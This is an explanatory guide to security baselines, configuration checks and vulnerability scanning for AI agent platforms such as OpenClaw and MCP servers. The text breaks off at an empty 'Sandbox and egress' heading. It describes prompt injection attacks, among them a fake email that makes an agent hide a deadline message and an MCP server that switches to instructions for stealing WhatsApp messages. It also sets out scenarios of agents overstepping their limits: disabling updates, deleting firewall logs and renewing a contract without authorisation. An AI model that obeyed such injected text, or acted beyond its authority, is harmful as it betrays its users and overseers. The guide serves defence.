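# Security baselines and routine vulnerability scanning for AI agent platforms

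## Agent platforms, security baselines and vulnerability scans

An AI agent platform runs AI agents by connecting a language model, which by itself only produces text, to tools, files, accounts and other programs, so that the text can trigger actions. When a person asks for something in ordinary language, the model can search the web, edit code or read a mailbox to do it. Because the platform holds passwords and runs commands, its operators have to secure it as they would any server. They write a security baseline, which is the minimum set of settings and controls that every deployment must meet, and regularly scan the system for departures from that baseline and for known software flaws. Both practices are much older than AI agents, but agents complicate them because an agent's behavior depends partly on text that strangers wrote.

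### The path of one request

Suppose a user sends a chat message asking an agent to check for urgent emails. On OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, the message first reaches the gateway, a long-running program that holds the connections to WhatsApp, Slack and other messaging services (OpenClaw, *Gateway architecture*). If the sender is allowed to message the agent, the message goes on to the harness, the files and settings around the model that set its instructions, tools and permissions. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the harness as the layer that manages prompts, tool access and the order of steps. The harness combines standing instructions, the user's message, descriptions of the available tools and perhaps notes from earlier sessions into one long text, which it sends to the model.

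The model answers with a request to use a tool, here one that reads the mailbox. Many tools come from MCP servers, programs that offer tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA), describes the steps: a client library turns the model's request into a protocol message, the server matches it to a tool, the tool runs, and the result returns along the same path. The harness may also load a skill, a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, for a kind of task such as sorting mail. The harness then adds the emails to the long text and calls the model again, repeating this until the model produces a final answer.

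The gateway holds most of the credentials. According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, it also holds the channel connections and the configuration, and by default it accepts connections only from its own machine. MCP servers hold permissions too. The NSA warns that when a user connects GitHub's MCP server, one blanket grant can let its tools read and write across both private and public repositories. The protocol makes authorization optional, and many implementations omit authentication entirely.

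Commands that the model requests can run on the gateway's machine, on a node (another device paired with the gateway) or in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and programs the agent can reach. OpenClaw's standard Docker sandbox has no network access and a read-only root file system. But sandboxing is off by default, and without it commands run with no approval prompt on the gateway's machine, which also stores the credentials. OpenClaw can also send a coding session to a throwaway cloud machine whose only credentials expire after ten minutes.

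Untrusted text mostly reaches the agent through tool results. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* lists web pages, search results, emails, documents, attachments and pasted logs as sources, and points out that the danger remains even if only the owner can message the agent. The model also reads an MCP server's tool descriptions and the instructions in a skill. Hostile text stored in memory can re-enter the model's context long after the original source has gone.

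### Prompt injection

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, used the urgent-email request as one scenario in a public attack contest. One of the messages the agent fetches is a fake marketing email that tells it to mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave that email out of the summary. If the attack succeeds, the agent does both, and the user sees nothing odd in the summary. The attacker works only through the text of the fake email, though a real attacker would first have to find out details such as the identifier of the message to hide. This is prompt injection, in which text placed in an agent's input makes it follow an attacker's instructions.

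The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data to the database engine separately, so that the engine never runs the data as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, that language models have no equivalent. A model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. David C therefore doubts that prompt injection will ever be fully eliminated, and advises designers to limit what a model can do if an injection succeeds.

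Developers use special tags to mark which text comes from the user, which comes from a tool and which is the model's own reasoning, and they train the model to give each part a different level of authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) investigated why this fails. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in the tags of five different roles, then trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the model's internal activations. Since the passages were identical across roles, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags.

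Ye and colleagues then applied the classifier to a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. With the correct tags in place, the classifier gave the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The average was 83% with all tags removed and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in user tags, which should have marked every word as the user's, so writing style had outweighed the tags. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where it measured the most. This is a correlation, but a second experiment suggests that style is a cause. In attacks that imitate a model's reasoning, rewording the text to remove that style while keeping the argument cut the success rate from 61% to 10%.

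Labeling fetched content is still worthwhile. OpenClaw wraps this content in boundary markers and removes strings that some self-hosted models would treat as real role tags. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such measures as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

How often attacks succeed depends heavily on the model. In the contest, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and the attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal) ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation and knew the exact action to aim for, advantages that real attackers usually lack. But they had only a single turn, and nearly every scenario also required them to hide the attack from the user. Even a 0.5% success rate is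 a risk, because emails cost nothing to send and an attacker can try many times. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, the probability of at least one success in 200 attempts would be $1 - 0.995^{200} \approx 0.63$. Real attempts aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide. The figures come from the contest's first round, in the last quarter of 2025, and newer models have since been released. The organiser, the security company Gray Swan, has repeated the contest through August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

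The Frontier Model Forum calls a model's resistance to prompt injection a probabilistic control, meaning that it works most of the time but nobody can predict when it will fail. A sandbox without network access is a deterministic control, since it blocks the connection whatever the model has read. An operator can verify a deterministic control by checking a setting, but has to test a probabilistic one with repeated attacks to estimate how often it fails.

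### Baselines and configuration checks

Ordinary IT has long worked with settings that someone can read and compare. *Baseline Configuration*, a glossary entry from Washington University in St. Louis, defines the term as a documented set of specifications that people have formally reviewed and agreed on, and that they may change only through a change control procedure. The change control requirement makes drift meaningful, because drift is a difference between the approved configuration and the one now running.

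Most organisations build their baseline from what NIST, the US standards agency, calls a *common secure configuration*, a recognised benchmark of secure settings for a particular platform. The best-known are probably the CIS Benchmarks. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), founded in 2000, now offers more than 100 of them, which volunteers from a community of over 12,000 IT professionals write by consensus. An organisation creates its own baseline by adopting the rules that suit it and recording its exceptions. Agent platforms have newer and less extensive counterparts, including the hardened configurations in OpenClaw's *Security* pages.

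For example, Rule 5.5 of the CIS Benchmark for Docker forbids privileged containers. Docker is one of the programs that agent platforms use to build sandboxes. It runs software in containers, which share one machine but are supposed to be isolated from it. Tenable's *5.5 Ensure that privileged containers are not used* explains that starting a container with the `--privileged` flag gives it every capability of the operating system's kernel and lifts the limits on hardware devices, so the container has most of the host's rights. The sandbox then does little to isolate an agent running inside it.

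Datadog, a monitoring company, tests the rule with two Docker commands. It runs `docker ps --quiet --all` to list the identifier of every container, including stopped ones, then `docker inspect` to print each container's name and `HostConfig.Privileged` value. A container passes if the value is false; otherwise, the tool reports a finding (one problem, with its evidence and severity). To fix it, an operator restarts the container without the flag and grants only the capabilities it needs.

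Some rules can't be reduced to a field like this. Wazuh, which makes an open-source security monitor, automated 98 of the Docker Benchmark's rules and left 19 for people to check by hand. One of the 19 requires that only trusted users control Docker, and a person has to judge who is trustworthy.

An automated check can also be looser than the rule behind it. Rule 3.16 requires permissions of 660 or stricter on the socket file through which programs send commands to Docker. A code of 660 lets the file's owner and group read and write, and gives everyone else no access. The Wazuh check treats the permission code as an ordinary number and passes anything up to 660. But each digit applies to a different set of users, so 646 passes even though its last digit lets users outside the owner and group read and write. Few administrators would set 646, but a pass still doesn't guarantee compliance with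 the rule.

### Vulnerability scans and the catalogues behind them

A vulnerability scan is an automated, repeatable search of a system for known flaws or unsafe settings. The scanner checks settings in the same way as the Docker check above. To find flaws, it lists the installed software and looks up each version in a catalogue of published vulnerabilities. This takes little time and few resources, so it can be repeated often, but it misses flaws that nobody has published. Scanners also raise false alarms, for instance when a supplier has repaired an old version without changing its number.

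The main catalogue is CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which the non-profit MITRE runs with US government funding. Each entry gives one flaw an identifier, so that suppliers, researchers and scanners all use the same name for it. NSA cites CVE-2025-49596, a flaw in MCP Inspector, a tool that developers use to test MCP servers. The tool accepted input without verifying where it came from, so an attacker could use a crafted message to run commands on the developer's machine. Version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw, so a scanner that finds an earlier version reports the CVE.

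CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. The base score combines how an attacker reaches the flaw (over a network or only from the machine itself), how difficult the attack is, what privileges it requires, whether a user has to do something, and how much the attack harms the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 or above are critical. The base score describes the flaw in general, so it does not account for whether a particular installation is reachable from the internet or under attack.

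EPSS, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates that missing likelihood. Its statistical model gives each CVE a probability that attackers will exploit it somewhere in the next 30 days, and the figures change daily. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains both systems. The two scores often differ because many severe flaws are never exploited. EPSS forecasts exploitation across the whole internet, so it doesn't give an operator the odds for one agent platform.

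The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue records flaws that attackers have used, whereas EPSS predicts exploitation. CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, adds a CVE to the catalogue when there is reliable evidence of exploitation and a fix or other clear remedy exists. The catalogue is much smaller than the full CVE list, and many organisations fix the flaws in it first. A flaw's absence from the catalogue is only weak evidence that attackers haven't used it, especially in a new kind of software whose incidents few people investigate.

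All four depend on knowing what is installed. A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of the components in a program, with their versions, suppliers and dependencies. When a new CVE appears for a library, an operator with an SBOM can search for that library by name instead of inspecting every system. An SBOM for an agent platform's own package covers the libraries inside it, but not the code of a remote MCP server, which runs on someone else's machine and may change without notice.

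### Unsafe settings, code flaws and unsafe behaviour

Problems on an agent platform come in three kinds, and each needs a different check and a different repair. One kind is an unsafe setting, where the software works as its developers wrote it but someone has configured it badly for its use. By default, an OpenClaw agent that runs outside a sandbox can read the transcripts of every other agent on the same gateway, including other users' conversations. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* defends this default by saying that one gateway should serve one person or a team whose members trust each other. The setting is harmless for a single owner, but it exposes users' conversations to each other when they share a gateway without that trust. The platform's audit command reports the default as information and raises it to a warning only when there are signs that the trust assumption fails. The repair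 is to change the setting or to give each group its own gateway.

Careful configuration may not protect against a flaw in the platform's code. OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*, an entry in an open vulnerability database, describes one such flaw. The guard was meant to stop the model from changing sensitive settings, but it relied on a list of forbidden settings that developers maintained by hand, and the list fell behind as the platform gained settings. A model under an attacker's influence, if it had access to the owner's gateway tool, could therefore make lasting changes to command execution, network behaviour or the forwarding of credentials. A new version of the software fixes the flaw, but an attacker could have already created unsafe settings, so an operator would do well to compare the configuration with the baseline again after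 patching.

The third kind is unsafe behaviour by a correctly configured agent. In the urgent-email attack, the mail tool worked, the agent had permission to mark messages as read, and every component could have been up to date. OpenClaw closes such reports without action if the injection bypasses no policy, authentication or sandbox. That rule is defensible because there is no faulty code to correct, but it means these reports produce no advisory or patch, so a version scanner cannot detect the problem. Operators have to test for this behaviour by attacking the agent, and they limit the damage by restricting what it may do.

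An agent can behave unsafely without hidden instructions or even an attacker. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from the Australian government's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies, warns that an agent with the goal of maximising uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts. In another of its scenarios, an organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install patches. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. ASD's ACSC lists this case under behaviour, but it also involves permissions. The agent could delete the logs only because someone had given a patch installer permission to do so, and a permissions check could have found that beforehand.

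## What published baselines for AI agents require

In 2026 government agencies, CIS and several companies published minimum requirements for AI agents. Few of these are as precise as the CIS rule against privileged Docker containers, which specifies one setting with one permitted value. The documents agree on much of what a baseline should contain, but most of their requirements name a kind of control, such as least privilege. An operator has to do a fair amount of work to determine which settings would satisfy them before a scanner can check a deployment.

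### Issuers and legal force

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* has the broadest official backing. ASD's ACSC wrote it in spring 2026 with cyber agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand, the rest of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. It is meant for government, critical infrastructure and industry, and according to its disclaimer it is general material rather than legal advice. The NSA, one of the six co-authoring agencies, published its paper on MCP in May. The NSA issues security specifications for US national security systems and defence contractors, but its MCP paper contains recommendations for any organisation that adopts MCP.

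In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published newer guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. "Super intelligence" is the term US agencies must now use for artificial intelligence, under an executive order of 29 September. The ten practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. They cover incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker directed. This excludes successful prompt injections, so the practices can't replace the earlier guidance.

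NIST may eventually provide something firmer. US federal agencies must apply security controls from its catalogue, SP 800-53, to their systems, and an overlay adapts a selection of those controls to one kind of system. The project page for NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned overlays, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents. When NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS on 20 October 2026, it had released a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI, but the page listed no draft for agents. Most organisations would not have to follow the finished overlays, since NIST tells them to use as many or as few of the suggestions as apply to them.

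US banks are under more direct pressure because the OCC (2026), a bank regulator, gave its examiners a framework for evaluating how banks use AI, including agents. The framework covers cybersecurity, testing and outside suppliers. The OCC calls the controls illustrative, but banks can't easily ignore a framework that their examiners use.

The remaining documents come from private organisations and have no legal force unless a contract or a company's own policy adopts them. In April CIS published three companion guides, the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents Companion Guide* (2026), the *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Companion Guide* (2026) and a third on language models. At the end of July, staff of the software companies Docker, Keycard and Snyk released the Agent Baseline, a set of 35 controls. *Six security outcomes for safely building, deploying and operating AI agents*, by Familusi,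 Manning and colleagues, explains the controls in detail, and Docker's *A new security baseline for enterprise agentic adoption* describes the baseline as a v1.0 draft. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) followed in August.

Nearly all the private authors sell related products. CIS is a non-profit, but it wrote its guides with two security companies, Astrix and Cequence. *Securing LLMs, AI Agents, and MCP* (Sander, 2026) calls Astrix, Sander's employer, the principal author of the agent guide. *CIS MCP Security Guide* (Dasher, 2026) presents Cequence's gateway product as the way to implement the MCP guide. Snyk (2026) launched an agent security product four months before the Agent Baseline came out. Docker makes container software and Keycard sells identity management for agents, so the baseline's requirements for sandboxes, short-lived credentials and component testing match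 what its authors offer. Docker calls the baseline vendor-neutral and open source, and according to Agentpedia (2026) the project discloses its commercial interests. The government agencies recommend most of the same controls, which is some reassurance. Familusi and colleagues also write that an organisation can extend its existing identity, sandbox and logging systems without buying a new agent platform.

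### Structure and what a machine could check

ASD's ACSC and its partners begin with five categories of risk. Privilege risks come from excessive access. In one scenario, a procurement agent has broad access to finance systems and contracts, so an attacker who compromises a minor tool in its workflow can approve payments. Design and configuration risks include checking permissions once at start-up and relying on the result afterwards. Behaviour risks cover harmful actions by the agent itself, such as deleting firewall logs. Structural risks arise when connected agents and tools pass errors or malicious instructions to one another. Accountability risks arise when nobody can reconstruct which component caused an action.

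The agencies then sort their recommendations by stage: design, development, deployment and operation. Appendix A lists ordinary security work to do before introducing any agent, including encryption, credentials that expire when a job ends, and regular tests of incident response plans. A machine could check some of this, for example by reading a credential's expiry date or comparing a registry of agents with the agents now running. But Appendix A also tells organisations to use only components whose owner fully understands them and accepts their risks, and a scanner cannot check whether the owner understands them.

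The NSA organises its advice by the parts of an MCP system. It recommends regularly scanning the organisation's network for MCP servers that require no login, run outdated or flawed versions, lack approval or have open connections to the internet. Because a server can change its network port, the NSA suggests comparing each scan with the previous one. Network scans can miss the many MCP servers that run on the user's own machine and exchange text with the agent through the operating system's standard input and output (stdio). These servers need no network port, so finding them requires searching the machine's files and processes.

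The CIS guides interpret the CIS Controls for AI systems. The Controls are 18 groups of general security practices, separate from the product-specific CIS Benchmarks. Organisations use Implementation Groups, which rank the practices by an organisation's risk and maturity, to choose how much to adopt. The MCP guide has the most material for a scanner. According to CIS's *Securing the Integration Protocol*, it covers the network addresses a server listens on, encryption in transit, and changes to the tools a server offers. The agent guide, which CIS's *Securing Agents and Autonomous Behavior* summarises, includes lists of approved tools and human approval for high-impact actions. A scanner can verify that an approval step exists, but not whether the person reads the request before approving it.

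In July CIS (2026) added a workbook, an interactive spreadsheet that covers asset visibility and governance, software and supply chains, and data protection. Teams use it to assign controls to systems and track progress. The workbook doesn't inspect those systems, so a control marked complete may not be in place. Microsoft's *CIS Controls v8.1 Mapping for AI Agent Governance* gives a rough idea of how much software could help. Microsoft judged 42 safeguards (the individual practices within the Controls) relevant to agents, and rated its own agent governance toolkit as fully addressing 28, partly addressing 10 and not addressing 4. These ratings describe features the toolkit offers, which an operator may not have turned on.

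The Agent Baseline is the most systematic of the documents. It groups its controls under six outcomes: Discover (7 controls), Constrain (4), Authorize (9), Observe (6), Validate (4) and Respond (5). Each control has a type, which suggests how to check it. A tester can check the eight enforcement controls by attempting a forbidden action and seeing whether the system blocks it. Software can check the six record controls by comparing the record with what is running, which a separate control, DIS-07, requires. The four assurance controls require test results.

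Familusi and colleagues keep the controls in a machine-readable file, `controls.yaml`, so a program can load their identifiers and text. It can't run them as tests, because the text doesn't specify the values that determine a pass or a failure. RES-01, for example, requires an operator to stop an agent and revoke its access within a period "appropriate to the potential impact". An operator has to set that period in minutes before the control can be tested. According to Agentpedia, the project rejects claims that a product or company is "Agent Baseline compliant". Huszcza (2026) recounts in *The Agent Baseline* that, at a panel about a week after publication, a reader told the authors she agreed with the baseline but didn't know what to do on Monday.

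OpenAI's guide is less like a set of scanner rules, with five principles and a seven-item checklist for heads of security. But it offers a helpful way to decide which agents to check first, based on the most consequential outcome each agent can complete before a person or another system must make an independent decision. By this measure, an agent that drafts a customer email for approval ranks below one that sends it. The drafting agent has still read the customer's records by the time someone approves the email, so OpenAI also advises limiting data access.

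### Requirements in common

The table compares eight requirements across five sets of documents. The CIS column combines CIS's summaries of the agent and MCP guides with the general Controls that the guides apply.

| Requirement | ASD's ACSC | NSA | CIS | Familusi and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Agents and outside components | MCP agents and tools, with versions | Assets, software and approved MCP servers | Agents, components and effective access | Agents, owners, access and approved tools |
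| Separate agent identity | Yes, with its own keys or certificates | No; logs record the identities involved | Identity checks for every tool call | Yes, linked to the user and task | Yes, distinct from staff identities |
| Least privilege | Yes | Yes, for MCP processes | Yes, for tools and resources | Yes, by use case and task | Yes, by task |
| Isolation | Sandboxes and separate network zones | Sandbox for each tool | Restricted server addresses; no sandbox rule in the summaries | Sandbox for each task | File, network and process limits |
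| Pinning | List of approved tool versions | Records versions but doesn't fix them | Signed components; new capabilities blocked by default | Approved version or hash, checked again at loading | Review of changed capabilities; no fixed versions |
| Logging | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, from request to result | Yes |
| Security testing | Red teaming and penetration tests | Code audits and network scans | General penetration testing | Attack tests, repeated after material changes | Malicious content and improper tool calls |
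| Tested stop procedure | Tested plans to contain an agent | No | General incident response | Yes, including revocation and fallback | Yes, with drills before broad autonomy |

All five documents include an inventory, least privilege and logs. Sander would start with the inventory, since an operator can't secure an agent or credential that nobody knows about. They differ on how complete the inventory must be. ASD's ACSC recommends denying access to any agent that is missing from the registry. Familusi and colleagues let an organisation set a risk threshold and leave agents below it unregistered, but an unregistered agent receives no credentials through the approved system. The two rules may protect valuable systems about equally well. The second also lets small experiments run without registration, provided they aren't using a user's existing login.

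Agents need their own identities so that they can be told apart from their users. Familusi and colleagues point out that most agents today act with a person's credentials, so every system records the agent's actions as that person's. An investigator then can't tell whether the agent or the person deleted a file, and an administrator can't cut off the agent without also cutting off the employee. The NSA wants logs to include the identities involved in each tool call, but this doesn't help much if the agent and its user share an identity.

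On pinning, the NSA's remedies fall short of the danger it describes. Its paper describes an attack in which a malicious MCP server presented a harmless instruction when a user installed it, then switched to a malicious one after its second use. The server could then steal WhatsApp messages by manipulating an agent that was also connected to a legitimate WhatsApp server. The version inventory that the NSA recommends might not reveal the switch, because a server can change its instructions without changing its version number. CIS and the Agent Baseline address the problem more directly. They call for comparing a server's current tools and instructions with an approved copy. If a remote provider doesn't publish a fixed version, Familusi and colleagues want another reliable sign of change and tighter limits on what the component can access.

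The documents also differ on what stopping an agent involves. OpenAI separates stopping the work from revoking the agent's authority, because ending a task may leave a valid token with another service, and revoking a credential doesn't halt work already in progress. Familusi and colleagues also include queued jobs, access the agent has passed to other agents, and shared components that could cause the same problem elsewhere. A useful drill would therefore stop a test agent, try its old token, and look for jobs still waiting to start. The Agent Baseline also requires a way to continue essential work without the agent, which could be a manual procedure. Otherwise, staff may hesitate to stop an agent the business depends on.

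### Low-risk tasks and growing autonomy

ASD's ACSC and its partners tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive process needs an agent, or whether the organisation could drop the process instead. The Agent Baseline, by Familusi and colleagues, plans for agents to take on more. It follows one job, the repair of a vulnerable software library, through four stages, with controls that tighten as human attention declines. A developer first watches a coding agent do the job, then leaves it running in the background. Later the agent becomes a service with several users, and finally it starts by itself at night when a vulnerability report arrives.

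OpenAI also expects agents to gain access and autonomy, but before each expansion the security team must document how the agent could fail or be abused, what can influence its decisions and which actions need approval. One of OpenAI's examples shows why a list of permitted transactions isn't enough. An agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and amount are within its limits, but nobody has authorised the agent to make a new contract. OpenAI addresses this by limiting the agent's authority to the invoice task and sending new commitments to an independent approver.

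The agencies and OpenAI are closer than the agencies' limit to low-risk tasks suggests. ASD's ACSC also recommends graduated autonomy, with continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or withdraw access. Its conclusion recommends starting with low-risk tasks and being cautious until standards mature, so the limit seems temporary. The agencies and OpenAI disagree mainly about what evidence would justify expanding access. The agencies think it is nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably, because the results of current evaluations can change with small differences in wording and only partly reflect real conditions. OpenAI is willing to expand access as teams gather evidence that their limits work.

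OpenAI's approach is more convincing for deterministic controls, such as a sandbox's network limits, than for the agent's judgement. Harm through permitted actions is harder to rule out. Familusi and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pursue the wrong objective while every individual action looks legitimate, and they rely on monitoring to catch this. Monitoring may detect an irreversible disclosure or payment too late. For those actions, the agencies' limit, or at least a human decision each time, seems the safer default. Under either approach, an operator still has to define "low-risk" for its own systems, and ASD's ACSC suggests classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility.

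### From "least privilege" to a test

Least privilege means that an agent has only the access its task requires. A scanner can't test this directly, because a configuration file shows what access an agent has but not what its task requires. For example, the task of the agent from the urgent-email request is to summarise one person's mail.

Someone first has to write down what the agent's job requires, such as permission to read messages in one mailbox. The Agent Baseline calls this record a capability profile (CON-04), which also covers files, network destinations, credentials, computing resources and running time. The record has to name the mailbox as well as the action. ASD's ACSC gives the example of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the user who asked.

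The scanner then needs a list of what the agent can do, called effective access in DIS-06. The agent's settings may not show this. If its MCP server holds a token that can read, mark, send and delete messages, the agent may be able to do all four through the server. The scanner therefore has to query the mail system for the token's permissions and check which of those actions the server offers as tools. If it can't get this information, it should report the result as unknown instead of a pass.

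The test compares the two lists. Let $N$ be the set of permissions in the profile and $E$ the set the agent effectively has. The agent passes if $E \subseteq N$, and every permission in $E \setminus N$ is a finding. If the server offers all four actions for that mailbox, the scanner reports marking, sending and deleting as three findings. The operator also has to decide how serious each finding is and who may grant an exception. Under DIS-03, every exception needs an owner and an expiry date.

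Removing the three extra permissions would prevent the fake marketing email from making the agent mark the deadline message as read. The agent could still leave that message out of its summary, because doing so requires only permission to read. The test also doesn't check whether the profile itself is too broad, so the original agent would have passed if someone had written "all mail actions" in it. Familusi and colleagues warn that teams drift towards the broadest profile available. Teams can use logs to find permissions that the agent never uses, but a person has to decide whether a rarely used one is needed for a yearly task.

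Some requirements cannot be checked by comparing lists. AUT-02, for example, limits authority to the current task and its duration. A coding service might have legitimate access to both Alice's and Bob's repositories but need only Alice's while it works on her request. A tester has to start a task for Alice and check that attempts to read Bob's repository fail during the task, and that attempts to read Alice's fail after it ends. OpenAI likewise recommends testing authorisation decisions against the expected result.

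Permissions that are each necessary can be dangerous together. CON-02 singles out the "lethal trifecta" of untrusted input, access to sensitive data and a way to communicate externally. A mail agent that needs to send replies has all three, because strangers can write to it, the mailbox is private and a reply can carry data out. It could pass the comparison with no findings, so the scanner needs a separate rule for the combination. The operator then has to break up the combination, for example by restricting recipients or requiring approval before each message is sent.

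## Baseline settings for an agent platform

An operator turns general requirements into a baseline by choosing a value for each setting on a particular platform. OpenClaw's *Hardened baselines* offers a short configuration to copy, called "Hardened baseline in 60 seconds", that restricts most of the platform. The operator then re-enables tools one at a time for the agents that need them. The configuration covers network access, senders, tools, files and commands, but the operator has to add settings for the sandbox, logs, resource limits and the agent's own accounts. Strict settings also remove useful functions, and OpenAI warns that controls that hinder legitimate work can push people towards less governed tools.

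### Network access and senders

The riskiest setup is a gateway that listens on every network interface and requires no password or token. OpenClaw treats anyone who gets into the gateway as an operator, so anyone who found the open port could use the agent's tools and read its conversations. Three settings in the hardened baseline prevent this. `mode: "local"` runs the gateway on the operator's own machine, `bind: "loopback"` accepts connections only from programs on that machine, and `auth` requires those programs to present a token, which is a long random string. The sample has a 30-character placeholder for the token. If an operator forgets to replace it, the gateway's token is a published string that would still pass a length check.

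OpenClaw already defaults to loopback on an ordinary host. In a container, it listens on all interfaces so the host can forward traffic to it, but it won't start that way without authentication. With loopback, the operator can't connect directly from a phone or a second computer. For personal use, OpenClaw's *Gateway exposure runbook* recommends an SSH tunnel, which carries the connection over an encrypted login session while the gateway stays on loopback.

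WhatsApp messages still arrive, because the gateway opens that connection itself. The operator therefore has to decide whose messages the agent will act on. In most failures here, as OpenClaw puts it, "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked". Setting `dmPolicy` to `"open"` is unsafe because it lets any stranger give the agent instructions. Under the baseline value, `"pairing"`, an unknown sender receives a code, and their messages are ignored until the operator approves it. The code expires after an hour, and each channel can have only three pending requests at once, so strangers can't flood the operator with them. Every new contact has to wait for approval, which suits a personal assistant but not a public helpdesk.

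In group chats, `requireMention: true` keeps the agent silent until someone mentions it. The baseline uses an asterisk to apply this rule to every WhatsApp group, so an operator who wants the agent in only two groups should name those two instead. Even when the owner mentions the agent, other members' earlier messages and quoted replies can enter the model's input. Setting `contextVisibility` to `"allowlist"` drops such text unless it comes from approved senders, though the agent may then miss part of the conversation it has to answer.

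An agent that serves several people can also mix up their conversations. Unless the operator sets `dmScope`, OpenClaw puts all direct messages into one session, and the agent could answer Bob from a history that contains Alice's messages. The baseline value, `"per-channel-peer"`, gives each sender on each channel a separate session. Someone who writes from both WhatsApp and Slack therefore has a separate session on each, unless the operator links the two identities.

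Two more lines, `sessions: { visibility: "agent" }` and `agentToAgent: { enabled: false }`, are meant to stop one agent from reading another's transcripts or sending it messages. But Alice and Bob share an agent, so its history tools can presumably still open Alice's sessions while it works for Bob. For a shared agent, `visibility: "self"` looks better because it limits those tools to the current session.

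### Identity and credentials

Signing an agent in to its owner's accounts is the quickest way to set it up, but an attacker who manipulates the agent can then reach whatever the owner can, perhaps including a password manager. OpenClaw recommends running the agent on a dedicated machine and operating system account, with its own browser profile and accounts, and without personal Apple, Google or password manager logins. A separate phone number also keeps the owner's private chats away from the agent. With separate accounts, the owner has to share calendars and files with the agent one by one, which is tedious.

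A long-lived API key in a file the agent can read is unsafe even on a separate account. An attacker can copy the key with one successful injection and use it until someone revokes it. OpenAI recommends issuing a token for each task and exchanging it for short-lived credentials, each meant for one resource and action. It also advises keeping credentials out of the text given to the model.

Docker keeps credentials out of its sandboxes with a proxy on the host machine. The agent sends a web request without credentials, and the proxy adds the login header on the way out. A hijacked agent can still misuse the credentials through the proxy, but it can't steal them. Short-lived credentials may expire in the middle of a long job, and someone has to run the service that renews them.

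### Tools and files

OpenClaw's *Configuration — tool policy* lists its four built-in tool profiles in full. `minimal` allows little more than a status report and maintenance, `messaging` adds chat and session tools, `coding` has files, commands, web access and scheduled jobs, and `full` filters nothing. If the operator sets no profile, the agent gets every core tool, so omitting the setting is unsafe.

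The hardened baseline uses the `messaging` profile and adds a list of denied tools, which overrides anything the profile allows. Denying command tools (`group:runtime`) and file tools (`group:fs`) changes nothing at first, because the messaging profile doesn't include them, but it keeps commands and file edits off if someone later switches the agent to the coding profile. Denying `group:automation` removes a maintenance tool that the messaging profile does include. It also blocks scheduled jobs, which the agent would need to set reminders but which an attacker could use to keep instructions running after the chat ends. Denying `sessions_spawn` and `sessions_send` stops the agent from starting sub-agents and passing messages to other sessions.

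The messaging profile still allows every MCP server that the operator has configured, whatever that server can do. OpenClaw's *Tools and plugins* suggests blocking these servers by adding `bundle-mcp` to the denied tools. Denying tools by name can also leave gaps. For example, denying `write` leaves `apply_patch` available, and both change files, so it is safer to deny the whole file group.

An operator with several agents needs a capability profile for each. OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* provides three samples. A personal agent has full access and no sandbox, a family agent can only read files inside a sandbox, and a public agent has chat tools but can't access files or run commands. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a similar scale for its coding agent, Codex, from `:read-only` through `:workspace` to `:danger-full-access`. These profiles are a good starting point, but they describe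 kinds of agent, so the operator still has to remove any permissions the specific task doesn't need.

The baseline sets `workspaceOnly: true`, which restricts OpenClaw's file tools to the agent's workspace, the folder assigned to it. Without this setting, an injected instruction could make the agent open a private SSH key or OpenClaw's own stored data. The setting doesn't protect those files if the workspace covers the whole home directory, which contains them. It also doesn't restrict shell commands, which have whatever file access their host or sandbox grants, so an agent that can run `cat` on the host can read files outside the workspace. One drawback is that the agent can't use a template or code library in another folder until someone copies it into the workspace.

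### Sandbox and egress

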